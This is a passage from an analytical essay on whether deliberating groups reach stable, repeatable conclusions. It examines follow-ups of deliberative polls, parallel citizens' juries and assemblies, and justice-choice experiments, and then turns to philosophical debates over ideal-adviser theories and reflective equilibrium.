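The index compares opinion only on the first and last days, so it can't show whether opinion had stopped changing by the end. Researchers would have to question a group's members repeatedly to see whether the changes shrink as the group settles. New Haven's three rounds of questions provide limited evidence of this. Views on the airport had largely stopped changing by the second round, but views on revenue sharing had not.

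Even a series of shrinking changes could mislead, because people may stop changing their views for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Niemeyer and colleagues cite the British Columbia assembly of 2004, whose proposal went to a referendum. Toward the end, members came under pressure to join a consensus so that the proposal would have more influence on voters. A survey in the final weeks might have recorded growing agreement, some of it tactical.

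A group may also settle because people leave. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the firmest skeptics walked out once they realized their view would not prevail, and the index was higher without them. Long processes give people more chances to drop out. If people on the losing side drop out more often, the final agreement partly reflects who stayed, and an early majority gains a further advantage.

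### A year after America in One Room

If the views people reach by deliberating are stable, people should stay near them after they go home, at least until they meet new reasons. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed participants for over a year after America in One Room, a large American deliberative poll. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy, staying in the same groups of about 13 throughout. A control group of 844 voters from the same survey panel answered essentially the same questionnaires but did not deliberate.

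Both groups answered before the weekend and at its end. They answered again in July 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and after the election. The researchers combined answers on the 26 proposals that most divided Democrats from Republicans into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' averages.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
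|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, two-thirds of the overall shift had disappeared, including most of the large shifts on immigration and foreign policy. Participants kept nearly all of their shift only on health care, where it was small. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the same period, the remaining effects appeared to disappear too. They did not ask the policy questions again after July 2020.

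Participants' interest in politics lasted better. In later survey waves, they followed the campaign more closely than the controls, were more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference in knowledge appeared only after the weekend, so participants seem to have kept learning on their own.

Just before the election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points among the controls. Some of this difference probably existed before anyone deliberated, because the controls started out 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, a gap larger than the average shift over the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by predicting participants' votes from their original characteristics. Their predictions of Biden's support were close for most people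 but too low among those with moderately liberal to centrist scores. In a further analysis, the weekend's leftward shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall. Deliberation may well have changed some votes, but the 28-point lead is a poor measure of how many.

Participants seem more likely to have changed their policy views back because they forgot what they had learned, or because their usual social circles and news sources drew them back, than because they met new arguments. The pandemic and bitter campaign of the following months might have exposed them to new arguments. But participants had moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and both shifts faded, so new arguments would have had to push in opposite directions on the two issues and nearly cancel each shift.

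If participants forgot good reasons, their views on the Sunday may have been closer to their full-consideration attitudes than their views the following July. If they mostly adjusted to the people around them, they may have done the same in Dallas, and their Sunday views would partly reflect who else was there. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by sending participants the briefing materials again a year later, without any discussion. Shifts that had faded through forgetting should then partly return.

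Fishkin and colleagues say that fading is no problem for public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice on a bill, but it helps less if we want to know what people would think after reflecting fully, since the answer depends on the week in which we ask. The follow-up is evidence that the views people form over a weekend change afterwards. We can't learn from it whether a different schedule would have led to the same views at the end of the weekend, because everyone attended the same event.

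### What a test of length would need

The assemblies in the OECD's data lasted much longer, averaging 19 days spread over 47 weeks. Comparing them with weekend polls would not isolate the effect of time, because the two also differ in their questions, their members' commitment and the kind of decision they reach. Neither Niemeyer and colleagues nor Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned the length of deliberation.

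A proper test would vary both the length of deliberation and the order of the arguments. Organizers could randomly assign some groups to deliberate for two days and others for ten days spread over several weeks. Within each set, half the groups would hear the case for a policy first and half would hear the case against it first. If time removes the order effect, the gap in final positions between the two orders should be smaller in the long groups. If time also removes the effect of early accidents, final positions should vary less among long groups with the same schedule than among short ones.

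Such an experiment would have to be large. If organizers divided sixteen groups, the number in New Haven, among the four conditions, the standard error for the change in the order effect would be twice the standard error for the simple order effect in New Haven. Even matching New Haven's limited precision would take 64 groups, half of them meeting for ten days.

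## What happens when different groups deliberate on the same question

Organizers have sometimes given the same question to several groups, or similar questions to the same group twice. These cases come closest to rerunning a deliberation. But when the groups reach different conclusions, we first have to rule out the simplest explanation, that they had different members.

### How far groups differ by chance

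Suppose a public is evenly split on whether to build a tram, and organizers draw an assembly of 100 people from it at random. The share of supporters in that assembly has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the organizers draw a second assembly the same way, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. Before any deliberation, the assemblies will therefore be more than 7 points apart about a third of the time, and more than 14 points apart about one time in twenty.

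Two assemblies drawn from an evenly divided public will start with opposite majorities 42 percent of the time. If each then follows its initial majority, as juries usually do, they will make opposite recommendations even though neither discussion affected the result. Opposite majorities are much rarer when the public leans clearly one way, occurring only about 3 percent of the time when 60 percent of the public is in favor.

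Smaller groups vary more. When two juries of 15 are drawn at random from an evenly split public, the difference in their initial support for a proposal has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and the juries start with opposite majorities half the time.

Organizers try to reduce this variation with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education, but these help only to the extent that those traits correlate with opinions. Pow and Garry, in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, describe two groups that met in Northern Ireland within five months of each other. One had 75 members and discussed social care for older people, while the other had 49 and discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. In religious background, the groups were 47 and 45 percent Catholic, close to the population's 45 percent. But 48 percent of the first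 group called themselves nationalists, who want a united Ireland, compared with 14 percent of the second.

The difference was more than 33 points, while chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 7. Two survey companies had recruited the groups by different methods, which may explain much of the difference. Participants also answered the survey at the end of each event, so a day spent discussing the constitution may have changed how some described themselves. The groups discussed different subjects, so we can't compare their conclusions. But if both had discussed Irish unity, they could easily have disagreed despite looking almost identical on paper.

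### The same jury twice

The cleanest way to remove differences in membership is to bring back the same people. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) did this online in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, giving jurors new pseudonyms so they would not realize that the same jury was meeting again to decide a similar case. Earlier research on social influence suggested that small early differences would grow into different decisions, as they did with the song downloads.

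The juries were as consistent from one case to the next as individuals were. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to group polarization, because juries reached consensus by strengthening the opinion most members held at the start. Combining people's separate opinions without discussion produced less consistent results.

According to a summary for trial lawyers on JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants in 259 online trials, and juries repeated their earlier decision about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent for groups that were only a tally of separate votes.

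Adding up votes made decisions less consistent, even though averaging usually cancels out individual errors. A narrow majority is easily reversed. Suppose three of five jurors favor a claim, and each juror has an 80 percent chance of taking the same side on a similar case. The chance that the majority takes the same side again is then only 65 percent, compared with 94 percent if all five had agreed the first time.

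This arithmetic also shows why the experiment may understate path dependence. Jurors given new pseudonyms can't tell who the others are, but they still remember the first discussion. If that discussion turns a three-to-two split into unanimity, and the jurors keep that opinion, they start the second discussion in agreement and would repeat their decision even if an accident in the first meeting had produced it. JD Supra reports that people were more consistent as members of a group than when they decided alone, as we would expect if opinions carried over.

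A useful comparison would be between the reunited juries and mixed juries, whose members had all deliberated before, but each in a different group. If carried-over opinions explain the consistency, the reunited juries should repeat their decisions more often than the mixed juries, whose members would bring opinions formed in different discussions.

The 63 percent match rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If verdicts are yes or no, it is about what we would see if every jury had a usual verdict and returned it three times in four. But some verdicts would match even between unrelated juries. If all juries said yes 70 percent of the time, any two verdicts would match 58 percent of the time. Some mismatches were also probably justified, because the cases were similar but not identical. Comparing juries with individuals is more informative, since individuals faced the same differences between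 cases. In that comparison, discussion did not noticeably add to the inconsistency people show on their own.

Two earlier experiments used the same disguise to study whether people want to keep working together. In *Did It Have To End This Way?* (Whiting, Blaising and colleagues, 2019), participants worked in several teams, one of which met twice without its members knowing, and privately listed any team they would refuse to rejoin. The researchers counted a team as fractured if at least half its members listed it. On a creative task, whether a team fractured the first time did not help predict whether it would the second time. But on a task with a correct answer, and on one that required members to resolve conflicting views, teams nearly always had the same outcome both times.

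If opinions behave like team spirit, path dependence should vary with the kind of question. A jury weighing conflicting views would usually reach the same conclusion if it deliberated again, whereas a group inventing a new policy might end up almost anywhere. That assumption is very uncertain, because a team can fracture over one member's rudeness, whatever it concludes about the task.

The second experiment used these differences between starts to help teams. In *Parallel Worlds* (Whiting, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the same team started afresh several times under new pseudonyms, then resumed with the names and conversation history from its most successful start. Resumed teams were significantly more viable than the same people making yet another fresh start. Because the best start was chosen by its score, some of that score would be luck. But such luck should not help the team at its next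 meeting, so the remaining advantage seems to come from the shared history. An early accident can therefore have lasting effects even when the members are the same, at least on how well they get along.

### Three juries on wind farms

Outside the laboratory, researchers have had to compare different groups of people. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues ran three citizens' juries in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014, reported in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (2021). Each jury had to propose principles for deciding where to put wind farms. Aberfeldy had a large wind farm within 10 kilometers, Helensburgh had one in the early stages of planning, and Coldstream had none built or proposed nearby.

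The researchers kept almost everything else the same. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, with the same two facilitators. On the first day, one witness gave an overview of energy and climate change, two argued for and against wind power, and two argued for and against onshore wind farms. The jurors worked in small groups to choose questions for the witnesses. On the second day, they chose the themes for discussion and agreed on a list of principles. Two of the five witnesses at Coldstream differed from those at the other juries.

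Jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each day. The table shows their average scores, with 0 as neutral and higher numbers as more favorable. The first scale runs from −12 to 12 and the other two from −14 to 14.

| Subject and jury | Start | After witnesses | After break | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power in general: Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Wind power in general: Helensburgh (14) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
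| Wind power in general: Aberfeldy (18) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| Wind farms in the area: Coldstream | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.67 |
| Wind farms in the area: Helensburgh | −1.29 | −6.93 | −6.93 | −5.93 |
| Wind farms in the area: Aberfeldy | 1.39 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −1.44 |
| Planning of wind farms: Coldstream | 4.40 | 2.73 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Planning of wind farms: Helensburgh | 1.36 | −3.50 | −5.36 | −5.71 |
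| Planning of wind farms: Aberfeldy | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.44 |

The day with the witnesses changed opinion most. Across all 47 jurors, it accounted for between 76 and 87 percent of the total fall on each scale, while opinion hardly moved during the break. This agrees with what Goodin and Niemeyer found in the Queensland rainforest jury. It also answers the objection that the Queensland jurors had spent three times as long on information as on discussion, since the Scottish jurors spent a day on each.

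But much of the effect came from one town, Helensburgh. Without it, the average fall on the first day was only about 1 to 1.5 points on each scale. The witnesses also always came first, when jurors had the most to learn. As in Queensland, information and discussion overlapped, and Thompson and colleagues accept that their labels for the phases may not match what happened in them. They also cite a 2011 Irish study in which people who received the same information packs without deliberating changed their opinions less than those who deliberated.

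Thompson and colleagues conclude that a jury's composition affected both how far opinion moved and in which direction. The evidence is much stronger for distance. Average opinion became less favorable from start to finish in all three towns on all three scales, as we would expect if the same arguments moved everyone the same way, perhaps by making wind power look more complicated than jurors had thought. But opinion moved much further in Helensburgh, where the average for wind power in general fell by 8.6 points, compared with about 2 in each of the other towns.

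As a result, the juries finished much further apart than they had started. The gap between Helensburgh and Aberfeldy on wind power in general grew from 3.9 points to 10.5. The first gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, while the second is about five times its standard error, if we treat jurors as independent. In the equation A₂ = a + b × A₁, b is about 1.7 to 2.8 for the three juries, depending on the scale, and a b above 1 means that differences between groups grew. Three juries are far too few to estimate b reliably, but they show that parallel groups don't always converge, even when they hear nearly the same witnesses.

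Helensburgh's jury was unusual from the outset. The recruitment company found that most people who agreed to come but didn't were moderate supporters of wind energy, so the jury lost many people who might have defended wind farms. Only 4 of the 14 jurors were women. The one juror who favored wind farms throughout reported feeling like "the only one", and several others said afterward that the discussions had backed up their views.

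The averages only partly fit the pattern of group polarization. On wind power in general and on planning, Helensburgh's average began slightly above neutral and then fell well below it. By the index used for the 21 deliberative polls, the jury first moved against its initial leaning. On wind power in general, though, the initial average is misleading, because a few strong supporters raised it while the middle of the group was slightly negative. Some jurors also became more favorable as the jury went on.

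The town itself could also explain the difference. Many jurors learned only during the process that a wind farm might come to Helensburgh, or that developers had failed to get another one approved nearby. Coldstream's jurors had no such information to consider. A nuclear submarine base employs many people in the Helensburgh area, and several jurors and one witness kept returning to nuclear power as a better option.

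Path dependence is a third possibility. Jurors chose their questions in small groups, so an early remark about nuclear power could have led to more questions about it and then to more reasons for preferring it. Most of the fall in Helensburgh came on the first day, when such a remark could have had this effect. With only one jury in each town, we cannot separate this effect from that of the town or the missing supporters. We would have learned more from two juries in Helensburgh, drawn from the same list and kept apart, than from one jury in each of two towns.

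The juries' principles also differed in at least one important way. Coldstream and Aberfeldy both asked for public involvement in planning, but Helensburgh did not mention it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a mini-public advising on national policy should include people from different kinds of places. That would make its advice less dependent on any one town, but it wouldn't show whether a second mixed group would give the same advice.

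### Two juries on health records

A better design gives the same question to two juries from the same population. Tully and colleagues (2018) did this in England for *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research*. They chose two juries of 17 people from 355 eligible applicants, using national demographics as a guide. Each jury met for three days, heard five expert witnesses and voted on how much control patients should have over researchers' use of their medical records.

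The two juries largely agreed. Of their 34 jurors, 33 supported using patient records for research. Twenty-four wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted researchers to use only the records of patients who had opted in, and three wanted no consent process. Both juries gave similar reasons and treated public benefit as a key justification. They differed in emphasis, with the first more strongly in favor of sharing records and the second wanting to give patients more control.

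Random selection of jurors could explain such a difference. If 71 percent of the public would favor an opt-out after deliberating, the difference between two random juries of 17 has a standard deviation of 16 points, or nearly three jurors. A small difference in caution is therefore no evidence of path dependence. Agreement between two juries isn't strong evidence against it either, because a chance event that sways only one jury in ten would usually affect neither.

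The shift in opinion is more informative. Seventeen people became more willing to share records, and only two moved toward giving patients more control. As in Scotland, something common to both juries seems to have pushed opinion in one direction. The reasons themselves may have done so, since many people know little about how researchers use medical records. But the juries also shared a design and an organizer, so any slant in the choice of witnesses would have affected both.

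### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands each asked a citizens' assembly to choose the best electoral system. Each assembly spent months on learning, consultation and discussion, and the three recommended different systems. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier et al., 2011) compares them.

| | Existing system | Recommended system |
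|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | One member per district, whoever gets the most votes | Single transferable vote |
| Ontario | One member per district, whoever gets the most votes | Mixed-member proportional |
| Netherlands | Proportional, from national party lists | Party lists, with more weight for votes cast for individual candidates |

Under a single transferable vote, each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. In a mixed-member system, voters choose a local member and a party, and extra members from party lists bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Both systems produce more proportional results than the ones the Canadian provinces had.

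The Dutch case is the easiest to explain. Seats in the Dutch parliament already matched votes closely, so the assembly had little reason to replace the system and looked for ways to improve it. Two rational groups could disagree simply because their existing electoral systems differ.

British Columbia and Ontario had the same electoral system and parliamentary tradition, and their assemblies both narrowed the alternatives to the single transferable vote and a mixed system. British Columbia's members then preferred the single transferable vote by 123 votes to 31, while Ontario's preferred a mixed system by 75 to 25. Support for the single transferable vote was 80 percent in one assembly and 25 percent in the other, a difference of 55 points. For two assemblies of this size, chance in the selection of members would give a difference with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

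The order of voting can't explain the difference between the provinces, because each province's winner beat both alternatives in paired votes. It first beat the other new system, then was approved as a replacement for the existing one by 146 votes to 7 in British Columbia and 94 to 8 in Ontario.

Fournier and colleagues argue that members made reasoned choices that fit the goals they cared about. But both Canadian assemblies said they wanted nearly the same things: fairer results, more choice for voters and good local representation. Those goals don't determine which system to choose, because the single transferable vote gives voters more choice among candidates, while a mixed system lets every district keep a member of its own. A slight difference in how much an assembly values choice over local members could therefore change which system it prefers.

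The fit between goals and choice therefore doesn't rule out path dependence. Members may have arrived with different priorities, so that the two assemblies differed from the start. Or they may have settled on their priorities as they talked, just as the residents discussing transport could have organized their debate around cost or around exhaust fumes. Either way, the chosen system would match the members' goals in a survey at the end. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how members ranked these goals before they learned which system served each one.

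Practical circumstances also differed. British Columbia's assembly worked with a legislature of 79 seats. If 30 percent had gone to party lists, only about 55 local members would have remained, and the average district would have grown by more than 40 percent, a serious drawback in a province with vast rural districts. Ontario's assembly proposed enlarging the legislature from 107 seats to 129, 90 of them local, so its districts would have grown by less than a fifth. An assembly that took the size of the legislature as given had good reason to be warier of a mixed system. The limit on seats would then be part of the question, so the two assemblies were answering slightly different questions.

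Staff may also have influenced the members. Few members knew anything about electoral systems when they arrived, so the people who taught them had unusual scope to shape their views. Thompson and colleagues cite research on Canadian citizens' assemblies that found the information sessions had the greatest effect on members' attitudes. Teachers can sway members without meaning to, for example by explaining one system more vividly. Fournier's co-authors include Kenneth Carty, who directed research for British Columbia's assembly, and Jonathan Rose, who was academic director of Ontario's. They know better than almost anyone what happened in those assemblies, but because they were staff themselves, they are not best placed to judge whether staff swayed the members.

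The limit on seats probably explains part of the difference, without any chance event in either discussion. It is unlikely to explain all 55 points, but we can't tell from the record how much of the rest came from priorities, teachers or the course of the debate. If a second assembly in British Columbia, with other members and other teachers, had also chosen the single transferable vote by a wide margin, we could attribute the difference to the province.

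### Choosing principles of justice

*Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, reports experiments that tested whether groups agree on how a society should distribute income. This is a question of pure principle, whereas choosing an electoral system is partly a technical matter.

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose to maximize average income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to see what real people would do in a similar position.

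They put students in groups of five and introduced them to four principles:

- make the lowest income as high as possible (a simplified version of Rawls's principle)
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor
- make the average as high as possible, while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

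The students practiced applying the principles, then had to discuss them and agree unanimously on one. If they chose a floor or a limit, they also had to set the amount. The experimenters then used the group's principle to select an income distribution, randomly assigned each member a place in it and paid them accordingly. If a group could not agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random.

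Of 81 groups, about 78 percent chose to maximize the average income with a floor. Another 12 percent chose to maximize the average without restriction, about 9 percent chose to limit the income gap, and one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The experimenters ran groups in Canada, the United States and Poland, and the floor was the most popular choice in all three.

That is an impressive degree of agreement on a question philosophers have disputed for decades. We would hope to see it if careful discussion led to one answer, but the groups might also have agreed because most students favored the floor before the discussion. If two-thirds of them did, and every group followed its initial majority, 79 percent of groups would have chosen the floor without discussion having to persuade anyone. A population with different starting views would then have chosen something else.

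The groups also agreed on less than it seems, because they did not settle on the same figure for the floor. One set of distributions from the experiments shows how much this matters. The amounts are in thousands of dollars a year, and the averages give the five income classes equal weight.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest income | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
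| Highest income | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Three groups could announce the same principle but choose different societies because they set different floors. A floor of 12 leads to option 1, which Harsanyi would also have picked because it maximizes the average. A floor of 14 leads to option 3. A floor of 15 leaves only option 4, which Rawls's principle also selects.

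Rawls had already considered a principle of this kind and objected that it doesn't specify how high the minimum should be. Someone who keeps adjusting the minimum until it feels right might be following Rawls's own difference principle without realizing it. The experiments don't rule that out, because the groups did not agree on the minimum. Influences other than argument also affect where groups set it. When Karpowitz and Mendelberg adapted this design, the minimum varied with the number of women in the group and the voting rule.

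Another objection is that the list of principles steered the groups. A floor combined with a high average is the obvious compromise between the first two principles on the list, acceptable both to students who cared about the poor and to those who cared about total wealth. Because the students had to decide unanimously or leave their pay to a random draw, groups would tend to choose whatever compromise the list contained.

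All four principles also concern the pattern of incomes. None of them bases income on effort or need, though many people think about fairness in those terms. In the practice session, the students learned to compare distributions by their lowest, highest and average incomes. This makes other considerations harder to bring up, as the EuroPolis briefing may have done with religion and human rights. Every group in every country worked from much the same list, so agreement across countries does not overcome this objection.

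The experimenters could test whether the list of principles explains the groups' choice by giving different groups different lists. One list might leave out the guaranteed minimum, and another might add rewards for effort. A third set of groups might get no list and write their own principles. If most of those groups also chose a guaranteed minimum, the list would probably not explain the choice. We would still want to know what minimum they chose.

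## Philosophical arguments about whether ideal reflection has one answer

The student groups that chose a minimum income picked from a short list and were under pressure to agree. Philosophers have asked what a single person would want without such constraints, if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. Many hold that the answer determines what is good for her. The full-consideration attitude, A*, is a version of this idea, and it is a single number only if ideal reflection can reach only one answer.

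### Informed desires and ideal advisers

Getting what we want can be bad for us, as when someone drinks bleach because she thinks it is water. One correction is to ask what she would want if she knew the facts. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt based a definition of "good" on this idea. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly and vividly represents to herself every piece of information whose content would affect her desires. For Brandt, whatever she would want afterward is rational to desire, and "good" means rational to desire.

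According to Velleman (1988), Brandt limited the information to the science of the person's day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that this implausibly makes a person's good depend on the state of science in her lifetime. Rosati (1995) considers the step from available to full information a natural development of Brandt's position.

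Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a second step. A person's good is what she would want herself to want if she looked at her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This step is needed because the informed person and the actual one have different needs. Someone who already knows when a film starts doesn't want to look up the time, but would still want her uninformed self to do so. Because the informed self acts as an adviser, philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Rawls and Harsanyi among the many who have endorsed or developed a view of this kind.

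Part of the appeal of ideal-adviser theories, as Loeb explains, is that they make a person's good depend on something in herself. This helps explain why people usually care about their own good, but it also means that the theory requires a determinate result. If two medical tests give conflicting results, a doctor can assume that one is wrong, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. On an ideal-adviser theory, however, something is good because the adviser wants it, so if two equally well-informed versions of a person give opposite advice, neither is wrong unless something marks one as the better adviser. In the notation of the first section, R now contains every reason, T has no limit, and the theory requires that s, the order of the material, make no difference.

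Writers disagree about how determinate the result of ideal reflection must be. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a post that crazy88 co-wrote, holds that a theory of what value is must give an unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a technique for finding out what someone values need only be reasonably accurate. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's online outline of this debate, replies that a good definition of baldness leaves some heads undecided, and that two possible lives may likewise be impossible to rank. That seems right for close cases, but it would be a poor defense if the undecided cases included whether to have children or leave a religion, since people most want an adviser for those choices.

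### Many ways to represent the same facts

Velleman objects that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that her desires may depend on which way she uses. Suppose a smoker learns her risk of lung cancer from a percentage, from a picture of a stadium with some of the seats shaded, or from a film of one patient's last month. All three may be accurate, but perhaps only the film would make her want to quit. Brandt's requirement that she represent the facts "vividly" and "repeatedly" doesn't specify which representation to use or how often.

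Brandt can answer that he counts only the effects of a fact's content, so if the film moves the smoker through its music, that effect is irrelevant. But nobody takes in content without some representation of it. Separating the effect of the content from the effect of the representation would therefore require a neutral representation, and it is hard to say what that would be.

A better answer is to give the smoker all the representations. Druckman's experiments suggest this works well for opposite wordings such as "95 percent employed" and "5 percent unemployed", because anyone can see that they describe the same situation. A film and a table of percentages don't cancel each other in the same way. She would still need to know how many viewings of the film should balance how many readings of the table, and the facts about cancer don't include that ratio.

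### Comparing whole lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable because an adviser must compare the lives a person might lead. He claims that some lives can't be judged by anyone who hasn't lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

Suppose an adviser tries out the candidate lives in turn and remembers each one. If she has been a banker in a large city, she will not experience life in a remote village the way someone who has known nothing else does. If she starts with the village, she will experience the city differently. Five lives can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten lives in more than 3.6 million. She experiences the same lives in every order, but each order could leave her with different preferences.

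Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. The forgetting keeps earlier lives from influencing how she experiences later ones. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be very unlike living it, so she may no longer be able to judge it as the person who lived it would. Sobel adds that the sudden return of the memories might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might find the life of the ordinary person she advises so limited compared with her own that she concludes the person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair at the thought of living with severe brain damage.

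He also points out that people's outlooks change over time. An adviser constructed from a woman at 20 may disagree with one constructed from the same woman at 60. Choosing one adviser looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for trading off their preferences.

According to gwern's outline, the philosopher Anton Tupa rejects Sobel's first claim. He thinks an adviser could assess a life without adopting its viewpoint, because knowing what something is like is different from evaluating it. This is probably the most promising reply, since we do judge some lives without living them. For example, nobody needs to be tortured to know that a life of torture is bad. The reply is less convincing when comparing two attractive lives with different pleasures, because the adviser may need to know what each is like.

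Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and cycles in the adviser's preferences. But the winner under a points system can depend on which other lives are being compared, and someone has to choose which system to use.

The outline challenges Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never err, on the grounds that every moral theory would fail if it needed an infallible judge. This is a fair defense of using an imagined adviser to find out what is good. It doesn't support the claim that her advice makes something good, because if her advice did that, she would have nothing to be mistaken about.

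In a later article, Sobel defends idealization against the further objection that it has no rationale unless values exist independently of what people want. He replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what her options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the experimenter cleanses the taster's palate between flavors, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order of tasting.

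Order effects are harder to remove when comparing lives than in the ice cream test. The taster's palate recovers, so we can find out what she prefers without the lingering taste of toothpaste. A person who has spent forty years as a monk doesn't return to a neutral state before trying marriage. Changing the order would show how much it matters, but not which order had revealed the person's real preference.

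### When the adviser is someone else

Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the adviser's character may differ from that of the person being advised. Norlin's (1995) review describes Rosati's example of a person who freely tells her friends about their faults. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but the person herself may lack it. The person might then have no reason to care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self craves it.

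Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others, for example, requires a different character from fully appreciating a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so thoroughly that she would have no personality of her own left on which to base a preference between them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also proposes a more modest standard, in which "full information" means everything this person is capable of knowing, so the adviser can keep her character. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her. Someone who wishes she were more sympathetic therefore has her own reason to listen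 to a sympathetic adviser.

Together these replies largely show how the adviser could be recognizable as the same person, but they do less to show that there is only one such adviser. What a person can know depends on what she has learned to notice, and many people could develop either sympathy or detachment but would struggle to develop both. Such a person has at least two possible advisers within her capacities, and her present ideals may favor neither.

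Idealizing people less also has a limit. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If so, a version of us without any limitations would have little claim to speak for us, but if we keep some of them, we have to decide which ones.

### Reflective equilibrium

Information alone doesn't tell a person what to do when her values conflict. For that, many philosophers rely on reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they agree. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for rules of inference, and Rawls made it famous in his work on justice. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, explains the standard distinction between a narrow form, which covers only principles and judgments, and a wide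 form, which adds background theories and anything else the person accepts.

Conflicts among beliefs can usually be resolved in more than one way. Suppose a man believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. He can regain consistency by giving up any one of the three. If he follows List's rule and treats earlier decisions as binding, he will give up whichever belief he considers last.

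He could avoid this by giving up the belief he is least sure of, whatever the order. That works as long as his confidence in each belief doesn't depend on the order. The experiments on trolley problems give some reason to doubt that it doesn't, since even philosophers' judgments of the cases changed with the order in which they were presented.

A simple model can separate the effect of order from other sources of disagreement. Suppose a woman considers five cases in which someone could save several people by causing one death. At first she finds this acceptable in cases A and B but not in C, D and E, where the death is the means of saving the others. She has three principles to choose from.

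| Principle | First judgments she must overrule | Exceptions in the principle | Total cost if an exception costs 1 | Total cost if an exception costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acceptable | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Never acceptable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptable unless the death is the means | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If she starts with A and B and adopts the simplest principle that fits, she will choose "always". Suppose she then overrules any new judgment that conflicts with the principle, as long as more of her accepted judgments support the principle. She overrules C by two to one, D by three to one and E by four to one. If she starts with C, D and E, she will choose "never" and overrule the other two. Both times her principle and judgments end in perfect agreement.

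She can remove this order effect by comparing all three principles against her first judgments. "Always" then loses, because "never" has a lower penalty however heavily she penalizes exceptions. But the best principle still depends on the penalty for an exception. She should accept the exception if that penalty is 1 and choose "never" if it is 3.

Her starting views also affect the result because they are given weight. Suppose her brother shares all her judgments except that he finds case C acceptable. If an exception carries a penalty of 3, his total penalty is 2 for "always", 3 for "never", and 4 for the principle with the exception, which conflicts with his judgment about C. He and his sister settle on opposite principles because they disagree about one case, even though they have the same information and give the same weight to simplicity.

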